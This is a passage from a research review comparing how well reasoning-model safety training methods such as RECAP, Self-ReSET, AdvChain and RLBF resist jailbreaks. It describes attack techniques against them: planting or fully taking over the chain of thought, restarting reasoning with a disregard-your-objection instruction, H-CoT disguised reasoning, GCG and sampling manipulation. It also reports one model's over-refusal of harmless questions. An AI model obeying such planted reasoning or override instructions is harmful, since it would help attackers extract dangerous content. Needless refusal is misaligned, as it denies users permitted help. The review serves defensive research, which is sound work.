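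*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) traces the idea to DAgger, a 2011 method for imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert. A system trained only on situations the expert faced does badly once a mistake takes it outside them, so DAgger trains it on the situations its own actions lead to. The paper also cautions that a model's own output is not always the best training material, partly because a teacher's guidance can become unreliable in situations unlike the teacher's own.

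In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a model learned safety from a teacher's predictions, either on text the model wrote or on text the teacher wrote. Training on the model's own text worked better, and training on the teacher's text could leave the model less safe than ordinary safety training did.

RECAP's prefills may also be a poor match for self-jailbreak. They come from a model that often accepts a harmful request without objection, whereas in self-jailbreak the model first recognises the harm and then makes excuses for complying. AdvChain's examples imitate that pattern better, but a teacher model still has to invent the excuses.

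However, Zhang and colleagues' own results show that the source of the reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. Their reproduction of RECAP took its unsafe prefills from the distilled Qwen 7B, which was also one of the models they trained. That model was therefore trained on prefills from its own earlier reasoning, yet RECAP was only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning in the test above. Self-ReSET also keeps its collection of errors up to date, cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe point and prioritizes stored errors, and no experiment separates the effects of these choices.

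RECAP's low scores in that test are consistent with its 98% in the original one because the tests differed. Peng and colleagues planted another model's reasoning about plain harmful requests, while Zhang and colleagues combined a jailbreak prompt with reasoning that the same model had produced in response to it. Each method did well on a test that resembled its training. Zhang and colleagues did not report Self-ReSET's results on the original RECAP test, and neither group compared its method with AdvChain.

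If an attacker can prefill the reasoning, RECAP's test is the more realistic one in an important respect, because the attacker can plant any text, not just the model's own. The argument against fixed prefills applies more directly to an attacker who can only write the prompt and must get the model to make the mistake itself.

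## Attacks that take over or restart the reasoning

An attacker who can write into a model's chain of thought can write all of it instead of just the first few hundred words, or wait until the model objects and then make it start again. Models trained with RECAP, which learn by continuing from flawed reasoning, withstood both attacks almost completely. The same models did much worse when the reasoning they were given looked reasonable.

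### Writing the whole chain of thought

To test a complete takeover, Peng and colleagues filled the reasoning block with another model's unsafe reasoning and added the marker that closes it. The model then had to start its answer immediately. The table compares safety scores on StrongREJECT with those from the milder test, in which the model continued from 200 planted words:

| Model and training | First 200 words planted | Whole chain planted |
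|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 79.2% | 70.3% |
| Llama 8B, RECAP | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Qwen 14B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 80.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen 14B, RECAP | 98.1% | 96.5% |

When the whole reasoning chain was planted, RECAP led by 27.8 points on Llama and 23.0 points on Qwen. The paper describes this as an improvement of over 35%, which is the average relative gain.

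During RECAP's training, the model could always reason further after the prefill, but here it could only change course in the answer itself. The result fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that retraining models with RECAP made their answers safe much more reliably than their reasoning. Rewarding the final answer seems to teach a model to judge the request again when it starts to answer, whatever the conclusion of the reasoning.

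Scoring only the answer is fair in this test, even for open-weight models, because the attacker wrote the reasoning and learns nothing from it. Anyone with the weights can carry out the attack. DeepSeek's API may allow it too, since one of its beta options lets callers supply the chain of thought.

### Restarting the reasoning after an objection

The second attack tests whether a model that has recovered once can be worn down. Peng and colleagues call it iterative prefill reset:

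1. The attacker plants an unsafe opening, and the model continues the reasoning and answers.
2. The attacker adds a sentence to the reasoning that tells the model to disregard everything so far and start again.
3. The attacker plants the unsafe opening again, and the model continues to a new answer.

The attacker can repeat the last two steps as often as they like. Peng and colleagues stopped after three rounds:

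| Round | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 69.7% | 97.4% |

The paper does not name the model, but the first-round scores match those of the distilled Llama 8B. Both second-round scores also match that model's scores when the whole chain was planted, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the decline levels off. It does for the comparison model, which gave 65, 93 and 95 harmful answers to the 313 requests. The RECAP model gave four, six and eight. These counts are too small to establish a trend, but they show no sign of levelling off, and an attacker could easily continue for many more rounds.

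The model's earlier reasoning, including any objection it raised, stays in its context. This may help the model, because it can read its reasons for refusing before each new attempt. An attacker who deleted the objection would only be repeating the first round. The attack therefore mainly tests whether an instruction to disregard an objection can override it, and the instruction almost never worked on the RECAP model.

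### Safe reasoning that turns towards compliance

Zhu and colleagues tested AdvChain on 150 pieces of reasoning that begin safely and then turn towards helping with a harmful request. Training on examples in which the reasoning starts to go wrong and is then corrected cut the attack success rate on the distilled Qwen 7B from 74.7% to 9.3%.

UnsafeChain, another training method in the test, rewrites responses in which a model failed to refuse as safe ones, so the training examples no longer contain the mistake. The attack still succeeded on 60.7% of requests to the Qwen 7B trained this way. On Qwen3-4B, it succeeded on 39.3%, compared with 30.0% without any such training. Training on difficult requests evidently does not help much if the model never sees a mistake being corrected.

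RealSafe-R1 complicates this explanation. It was trained on 15,000 examples of safety-aware reasoning, 15 times as many as AdvChain, and the attack succeeded on 14.7% of requests. That is only eight more successes than against AdvChain, which could be due to chance. A model can apparently learn to resist this attack from a large amount of safe reasoning. However, RealSafe-R1 also refused 66.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 18.0% for AdvChain. AdvChain's clearer advantages are that it needs less data and causes far fewer needless refusals.

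Zhu and colleagues also counted responses that contained typical refusal phrases. For the untrained Qwen 7B, 35.3% of responses contained such phrases and 74.7% were judged harmful. These shares add up to 110%, so if both describe the same responses, at least 10% contained refusal phrases and were still harmful. A test that only searched for refusal phrases would have counted these as safe.

### Reasoning that hides the harm

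H-CoT, an attack published in 2025, gives the model imitation reasoning in which nothing looks clearly wrong. The attacker gradually introduces the harmful intent in steps that resemble the model's own harmless reasoning and play down how serious the request is. Unlike the attacks above, H-CoT puts this reasoning in the user's message, so it needs no prefill access.

Suppose the bookshop assistant reads the reasoning "The customer wants to know who the murderer is, so I'll tell them," which directly contradicts its instructions. In a disguised version, the reasoning might be that the customer teaches a writing course, that a worksheet on plot structure would be useful, and that the worksheet should list each clue and the character it points to. Each step sounds helpful, but the finished worksheet names the murderer. A model that has learned to notice the moment when reasoning turns bad may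 not find one here.

Two studies tested models trained for recovery on H-CoT prompts. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Self-ReSET, used prompts built from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and compared their method with their own reproduction of RECAP. Zhou and colleagues compared RECAP with SARA, their method that also rewards safe reasoning. The table shows safety scores:

| Study and model | Untrained | RECAP | The study's own method |
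|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, distilled Qwen 7B | 0% | 2.0% | 23.5% (Self-ReSET) |
| Zhang, distilled Llama 8B | 0% | 10.5% | 37.0% (Self-ReSET) |
| Zhou, distilled Qwen3-8B | 16% | 50% | 52% (SARA) |
| Zhou, distilled Qwen 14B | 16% | 56% | 56% (SARA) |

On the distilled Qwen 7B, RECAP did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which scored 3.0%. Self-ReSET did clearly better, but the attack still succeeded in about three quarters of attempts against Qwen and almost two thirds against Llama.

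RECAP looks much stronger in Zhou and colleagues' results. They used different models and a different judge, and their untrained models also scored higher, so the scores are not directly comparable. Judging by the percentages, they probably tested about 50 requests, so a score of 50% would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 37% to 63%.

The study used the same judge for both attacks, so the results can be compared. The same two RECAP models gave safe answers 99.4% and 99.0% of the time when openly unsafe reasoning was planted, but the models' scores under H-CoT were more than 40 points lower.

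### Why disguised reasoning works better

The contrast suggests that these models learned to reject openly unsafe reasoning far better than reasoning whose harm is disguised. This is plausible for RECAP, because Peng and colleagues used a safety classifier to choose its unsafe prefills, so the model practised mostly on harm that a classifier could recognise.

Self-ReSET also relies on a classifier, but it cuts the reasoning at the first flagged point, so training uses text that has only just become unsafe. This text may resemble H-CoT more closely than RECAP's 500-word prefills do, but no experiment has tested whether that similarity explains the higher scores.

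SARA scored almost the same as RECAP under H-CoT, which is more surprising because its reward for recognising harm early should help against disguised reasoning. The reward may not help if the model cannot recognise the harm.

However, the tests differ in more than disguise. Zhou and colleagues generated their openly unsafe prefills the same way for training and testing, so the model had already trained on similar ones. H-CoT also disguises the request itself as something a teacher needs. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test the same disguised requests with and without the imitation reasoning.

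Zhang and colleagues' other test suggests that the type of request matters. With complete unsafe reasoning planted in the distilled Llama 8B, their version of RECAP scored 40.7% on jailbreak prompts, while Peng and colleagues' version scored 98.1% on plain requests. This gap is too large to be due to chance, though the two versions also differ in their training data. When the model starts to answer, it can still see what the user wants from a plain request, but a jailbreak prompt hides this, so a second look at the request helps less.

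### Refusing before the reasoning starts

If the reasoning can be corrupted, a model could instead settle on a refusal before it starts to reason. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* tested a method that seems to work this way. The training uses pairs of prompts, each consisting of a plain harmful request $x$ and a jailbreak version $x'$ of the same request. The chat template ends both with the same few tokens, typically about six, including the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The training minimises

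$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \big\lVert h_\theta(x')_{\ell,t} - h_{\text{ref}}(x)_{\ell,t} \big\rVert^2\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$ and shared token $t$, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the model before training. By the time the model starts to reason about the jailbreak prompt, its state should resemble the one that the plain request would have produced. The training never touches the reasoning itself.

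The researchers then took jailbreak prompts that the original model had complied with and placed the original model's complete reasoning in the trained model's reasoning block. All five trained models refused at least 98% of the time. A second method, which trains a model to reproduce the reasoning and answer it gives to the plain request, failed on most of the five models. Models trained on the text of good reasoning seem to depend on that reasoning being present.

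On Qwen3-8B, the researchers also planted the first sentence of a compliant answer after the reasoning, and the trained model still refused all 82 prompts. When they left the reasoning block open instead, the model continued the compliant reasoning for an average of 342 more tokens before changing course, and refused 95% of the time. It was not trained on recovery examples, so a model can evidently overrule planted reasoning without such training.

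These results look far better than RECAP's 40.7% in a similar test by Zhang and colleagues. But the jailbreak prompts in the test resembled those used in training, and the researchers detected refusals by their wording. The protection is also of little use for models with open weights. The researchers made the trained Qwen3-8B comply with most jailbreak prompts by subtracting a single direction from its internal states.

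### How adaptive these tests are

Peng and colleagues describe their two attacks as adaptive, which is accurate in the sense that the attacker knows how the defence works and targets the behaviour that RECAP teaches. One attack takes over the whole chain of thought, so the model has no opportunity to reconsider, and the other restarts the reasoning to try to undo any reconsideration.

The attacker never adapts to the trained model's responses. The sentence that restarts the reasoning was fixed, and the unsafe openings came from another model. Peng and colleagues did not revise either to work better against RECAP. In the takeover test, they also always chose the most probable next token, so the attacker did not benefit from repeated sampling.

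AdvChain's test is less adaptive, although Zhu and colleagues also call it adaptive. They built the 150 cases from the refusals of one untrained model and gave the same cases to every model, so the cases were not tailored to AdvChain. Zhang and colleagues used H-CoT prompts built for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

H-CoT was by far the most successful attack on the RECAP models, although it was not designed to defeat RECAP. It succeeded on 44% to 98% of attempts, while the attacks Peng and colleagues designed to defeat RECAP succeeded on less than 4%. By the standards of Carlini and colleagues, an attack built for a defence should beat one that was not. The tests used different requests and judges, but a gap this large still suggests that Peng and colleagues' attacks are far from the worst case.

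Peng and colleagues also report one optimisation-based attack, which used GCG to try to make the model's reasoning begin by agreeing to the request. On AdvBench, the RECAP-trained Llama model scored 88.1%, meaning the attack succeeded on about 12% of requests, compared with a score of 71.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It is unclear from the description of the results whether the search ran against the RECAP-trained model itself or reused suffixes found for another version, which affects how demanding the test was.

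The activation consistency study used a more adaptive attacker. For each defended model, the researchers trained a separate language model to write jailbreak prompts, rewarding it when the target complied. In testing, each attacker had up to 40 attempts at each request and could see how its earlier attempts had failed. The attackers succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests to the original models. Against the defended versions, they succeeded on at most 1% for three models, 14% for Qwen3-1.7B and 33% for Gemma 4. Each attacker had a small training budget of about 1,800 attempts and wrote only prompts, not reasoning.

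No published study appears to have optimised planted reasoning against a model trained with RECAP, AdvChain or Self-ReSET. The FAR.AI study gives some idea of what such an attack might achieve. A reasoning prefill tailored to gpt-oss succeeded on 92.2% of requests, while all the generic prefills together succeeded on only 25% for the larger version of the model. A RECAP model might resist a tailored prefill better, because the developers of gpt-oss may not have trained it on planted reasoning as RECAP does. Until someone tests this, RECAP's scores of 96% to 98% are best read as an upper limit on its safety against an attacker who controls the reasoning.

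## Whether the training carries over to new attacks and new harms

RECAP models almost always rejected openly unsafe reasoning, but they did much worse under H-CoT, which disguises the harm. A developer cannot train on every attack, so the value of course reversal depends on how far it extends beyond the training examples. Researchers have tested this with prefills from other sources, jailbreak prompts and altered sampling settings, but not with kinds of harm that the training left out.

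### Prefills from another source

A model could learn to recognise the style of the prefills it trained on instead of the harm in them. RECAP avoided this on Qwen3-4B. When Peng and colleagues trained the model on prefills from a Llama model, it resisted Qwen-written reasoning just as well. Training on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples also worked against prefills from a model that had written none of the training data.

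The content of a prefill seems to matter more than which model wrote it. In Peng and colleagues' test, the prefills came from two small models that tend to comply openly with harmful requests, and the requests were plain. In the Self-ReSET study, Zhang and colleagues used their reproduction of RECAP to train the distilled Qwen 7B on prefills it had written itself, yet it usually failed to recover from unsafe reasoning about jailbreak prompts. Length also matters, since the recovery-trained Gemma model refused far less often after 500 prefilled tokens than after 100.

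### Attacks that change only the prompt

Many API users cannot prefill anything, so they have to rely on jailbreak prompts. RECAP's training includes no such prompts. Peng and colleagues tested the distilled Llama 8B on two collections of them, WildJailbreak and Fortress, and on three specific attacks. Fortress consists of 500 prompts that experts wrote about threats to national security and public safety. The table shows safety scores:

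| Test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Fortress | 68.9% | 86.8% |
| Requests disguised as code | 51.9–63.1% | 78.9–84.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 61.2% | 84.0% |
| GCG | 71.0% | 88.1% |

RECAP more than halved the share of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, Fortress, ReNeLLM and GCG, but between 11% and 21% of the model's answers to these attacks were still unsafe, compared with 1.3% when the attacker planted reasoning about a plain request. The model also answered more of the innocent questions in XSTest, so the improvement didn't come simply from refusing more often.

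Some of the improvement probably comes from course reversal itself. GPT-4o flagged the distilled Qwen 14B as questioning or revising its own reasoning in 74.2% of WildJailbreak responses after RECAP, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In one published example, a Fortress prompt spelled out the name of a gun accessory in unusual characters. Both versions of the model decoded the name, but the ordinary version continued towards helping while the RECAP version considered whether it should.

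Reset training carried over less well. On the same Llama model, it scored 74.0% on WildJailbreak, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, and 78.5% on Fortress. This fits the earlier result that AutoDAN often succeeded against models with a reset token.

Zhang and colleagues tested Self-ReSET on four sets of jailbreak prompts. Besides WildJailbreak and Fortress, they used 200 prompts from a collection covering 20 jailbreak methods ("Mixed" in the table below), and prompts that an attack model called Jailbreak-R1 had written from the requests in StrongREJECT. Each safety score is an average over four responses per prompt:

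| Model and training | WildJailbreak | Mixed | Jailbreak-R1 | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 70.5% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 7B, RECAP | 74.9% | 84.9% | 83.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B, Self-ReSET | 91.3% | 95.6% | 93.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 88.2% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Llama 8B, RECAP | 93.0% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 81.5% |
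| Llama 8B, Self-ReSET | 94.6% | 97.3% | 98.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 82.8% | 89.8% | 91.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, RECAP | 80.2% | 87.9% | 90.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET | 95.1% | 98.0% | 97.4% | 77.2% |

Self-ReSET scored highest on every set. WildJailbreak is not a fully independent test, because it also supplied some of the training requests. The rest came from *STAR-1* (2025), a safety dataset. The training requests were undisguised, so the disguises in the test were new to the model, but the subjects of the test requests may have been familiar.

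This overlap cannot explain most of the improvement. Ordinary reinforcement learning used the same training requests, and Self-ReSET's lead over it was just as clear on Fortress (13.5 to 16.0 points) as on WildJailbreak (6.8 to 20.8 points). Zhang and colleagues also used different classifiers for the training rewards and the test, so the models could not have raised their scores just by learning the quirks of the test classifier.

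A special token can help reasoning models against unfamiliar attacks too. In *Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models to emit a token that starts a review of what they have written so far. This cut the rate of harmful output from 13.8% to 4.1%. They also report better safety under several attacks, including one designed against this defence, even though the training included no attacks.

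A model can score well on average across jailbreak sets and still be weak against one style of attack. *aiXamine* (2026) tested general-purpose models, including several versions of Grok and GPT, on different styles of jailbreak and found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst style. With Self-ReSET, the distilled Qwen 7B also had a large gap, scoring above 80% on all four sets but only 23.5% under H-CoT.

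### Why the two studies of RECAP disagree

Peng and colleagues report large gains from RECAP on Qwen3-4B. In Zhang and colleagues' reproduction, RECAP did slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B in all four jailbreak sets. The differences of 0.2 to 2.6 points could easily be noise with a few hundred prompts per set, but the lack of any improvement is surprising.

Both studies used 500-word prefills from the distilled Qwen 7B on half of the safety-related requests, and both trained with DAPO. They differed in other ways, taking the original settings from Peng and colleagues' main experiments:

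| | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 model | 4B, always reasons | 8B, can also answer without reasoning |
| Harmful training requests | 1,000 | 1,500, partly from WildJailbreak |
| Passes through the training data | 1 | 6 |
| Safety reward | Continuous score | Pass or fail |
| Main safety judge | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 |

The distilled Llama 8B allows a closer comparison, because both groups trained it and tested it on WildJailbreak and Fortress. Peng and colleagues also trained a version with a pass-or-fail reward. The next table shows how much RECAP reduced the share of unsafe answers relative to ordinary reinforcement learning:

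| Distilled Llama 8B | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| Original, continuous reward | 58% | 58% |
| Original, pass-or-fail reward | 34% | 34% |
| Reproduction, pass-or-fail reward | 43% | 28% |

The two studies roughly agree when they use the same type of reward. A continuous score gives a higher reward to whichever of two unsafe answers is closer to acceptable, while a pass-or-fail score gives both the same reward. The choice of algorithm seems to matter much less, since RECAP kept most of its advantage when Peng and colleagues replaced DAPO with a related algorithm, GRPO.

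The reward cannot explain why RECAP failed to help Qwen3-8B, because RECAP helped both distilled models with a pass-or-fail reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed prefills are less useful to stronger reasoning models, whose own mistakes differ from the prefilled ones. The Qwen3-4B result makes this less convincing. Both Qwen3 models scored 95.2% on plain StrongREJECT requests before training, yet RECAP still raised the 4B model's score with planted reasoning well above that of ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the reproduction did not test planted reasoning, so RECAP might have helped Qwen3-8B on that test without helping it against jailbreak prompts.

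The prefills may also have differed. Peng and colleagues used a classifier to select unsafe ones, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention such a filter in describing their reproduction. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen 7B gave safe answers to 40.1% of StrongREJECT requests, so without a filter many of its prefills could have been safe. Peng and colleagues found that training on safe prefills made the model less safe.

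A third possibility is that the reproduction stopped too early. In the original study, ordinary reinforcement learning did better on jailbreak prompts at first, and RECAP overtook it later. The reproduction trained Qwen3-8B for about 280 steps (six passes through 3,000 requests in batches of 64), which may not have been enough.

Neither a missing filter nor short training explains by itself why the two distilled models improved and Qwen3-8B did not. Peng and colleagues have since released their code, so another group could train Qwen3-8B with the original prefills and reward.

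### RLBF under GCG and altered sampling settings

An attacker who can change the sampling settings does not need to alter the prompt or the response. The most common setting is the temperature $T$. If the model gives token $i$ the raw score $\ell_i$, the software picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j / T)}.$$

Higher temperatures make improbable tokens more likely. Suppose a model that has started a harmful answer has a 90% chance of backtracking at $T=1$ and a 10% chance of continuing. At $T=2$, the odds of backtracking fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the chance of continuing rises to 25%. Other settings allow only the most probable tokens, which excludes a backtrack token if it ranks too low.

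Sel and colleagues tested RLBF, their method that trains a model to delete violations, against this attack and GCG. They state that neither attack appeared in the training data or the reinforcement learning stage. These are the attack success rates:

| Training | GCG, AdvBench | GCG, HEx-PHI | Sampling, MaliciousInstruct | Sampling, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 65.6% | 36.5% | 84.3% | 54.9% |
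| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.6% | 38.3% | 81.8% | 51.7% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10.7% | 13.4% | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| BSAFE+ (fine-tuning only) | 6.6% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| RLBF | 4.7% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 3.7% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward, minus the parts about backtracking, barely helped. BSAFE+ accounts for nearly all of RLBF's improvement, although it teaches a model only to delete violations that someone else inserted into a good answer. If the comparison is sound, learning to delete inserted text carries over to attacks that make the model write the harmful text itself.

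Caution is warranted because the instruction-tuned figures may come from a different model and the test requests may have been easy to recognise as harmful. With no attack, BSAFE+ models gave harmful answers to 14% to 17% of direct requests taken from real conversations, but under GCG they gave harmful answers to only about 6% of the benchmark requests. GCG is an optimised attack and should not make a model safer, so the two sets of requests must differ a great deal.

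The results for altered sampling agree better with other studies, in which recovery examples and reset tokens also worked well when sampling varied. Altered sampling may be easier to resist because the context still contains an ordinary harmful request and the model's own response, much as it did in training.

### Harms absent from training

Suppose the bookshop assistant has learned to stop when it starts to reveal the ending of a novel. If it has learned something general about keeping information private, it might also stop when it starts to reveal what another customer has bought. Or it might have learned only to stop revealing endings. To find out, its developers would have to leave customer records out of the training and then test the assistant on them.

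Sel and colleagues report results for ten kinds of harm, but this experiment did not test whether the training carries over to new kinds. They inserted harmful text into the responses of three small RLBF models and measured how often each model prevented the attack, with rates from 92% to 98%. The average rates were lowest for sexually explicit content and illegal drugs, and highest for hate speech, politics and health. All 30 published rates are multiples of 2%, so each probably comes from about 50 cases. The difference between 92% and 98% would then be only three cases.

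No category was held out of training. The instructions for generating the training violations list all ten categories in the published results, plus eight that were not reported, such as firearms, harassment and religion.

RLBF's format could make an unfamiliar harm harder to handle, because the model has to name the type of violation before it deletes anything, though broad labels such as "dangerous content" might cover many new cases. The critic that supplies the rewards is also more flexible than these labels, since it is instructed to look for any safety violation.

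RECAP and Self-ReSET also leave the question open. RECAP took its harmful requests from BeaverTails, which *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes as covering 14 categories of harm, while *STAR-1* sorts its requests into eight. Neither study reports leaving a category out of training. Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on 400 plain requests from HarmBench, which cover seven categories, but published only overall scores.

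In all three methods, a classifier or critic decides what counts as harmful during training, so a harm that it misses goes unpenalized. Sel and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with a weaker critic, which was right 82% of the time on their validation set instead of about 98%. The attack success rate on direct requests rose only from 1–2% to 2–4%, which suggests that scattered mistakes do little damage. But a critic that consistently missed one kind of harm could raise the success rate for that kind much more, and the overall rate might barely change.

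Research on other kinds of safety training gives some reason to expect transfer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that removing the weights involved in one category of harmful answers also reduced harmful answers in other categories. The researchers had excluded requests that belonged to both categories, so the effect was not simply due to overlapping data. If different harms share a mechanism, a model might learn one signal for when to change course. But removing weights makes the model less likely to write harmful text, whereas course reversal requires it to detect that text and respond.

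*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) contains less encouraging evidence. It fine-tuned models on one narrow area of safety, such as harassment, and tested them on others, such as chemical and biological threats. It excluded HarmBench's copyright requests because even its most thoroughly trained models did badly on them. The most likely explanation it gives is that the training data had few good examples about copyright, which would mean that broad safety training had not filled the gap. Training on one area and testing on others would also work for studying course reversal, with a harmful prefill added to each test request.

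The same question applies to new languages and to images. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in 43 languages and reports that the training carried over to 16 others. This was ordinary safety training, so it does not show whether a model would change course after a harmful opening in an unfamiliar language. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) is closer to course reversal because its models reflect on and correct unsafe answers to requests that combine text and images. But it trains on such requests directly, so it cannot show whether reversal learned from text alone extends to images.

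No published study of recovery examples, reset tokens, backtracking or the three reasoning methods appears to have tested whether course reversal carries over to a category of harm, a language or a type of input left out of training. Peng and colleagues list other languages and images as future work, and suspect that models may be even easier to mislead in those settings.
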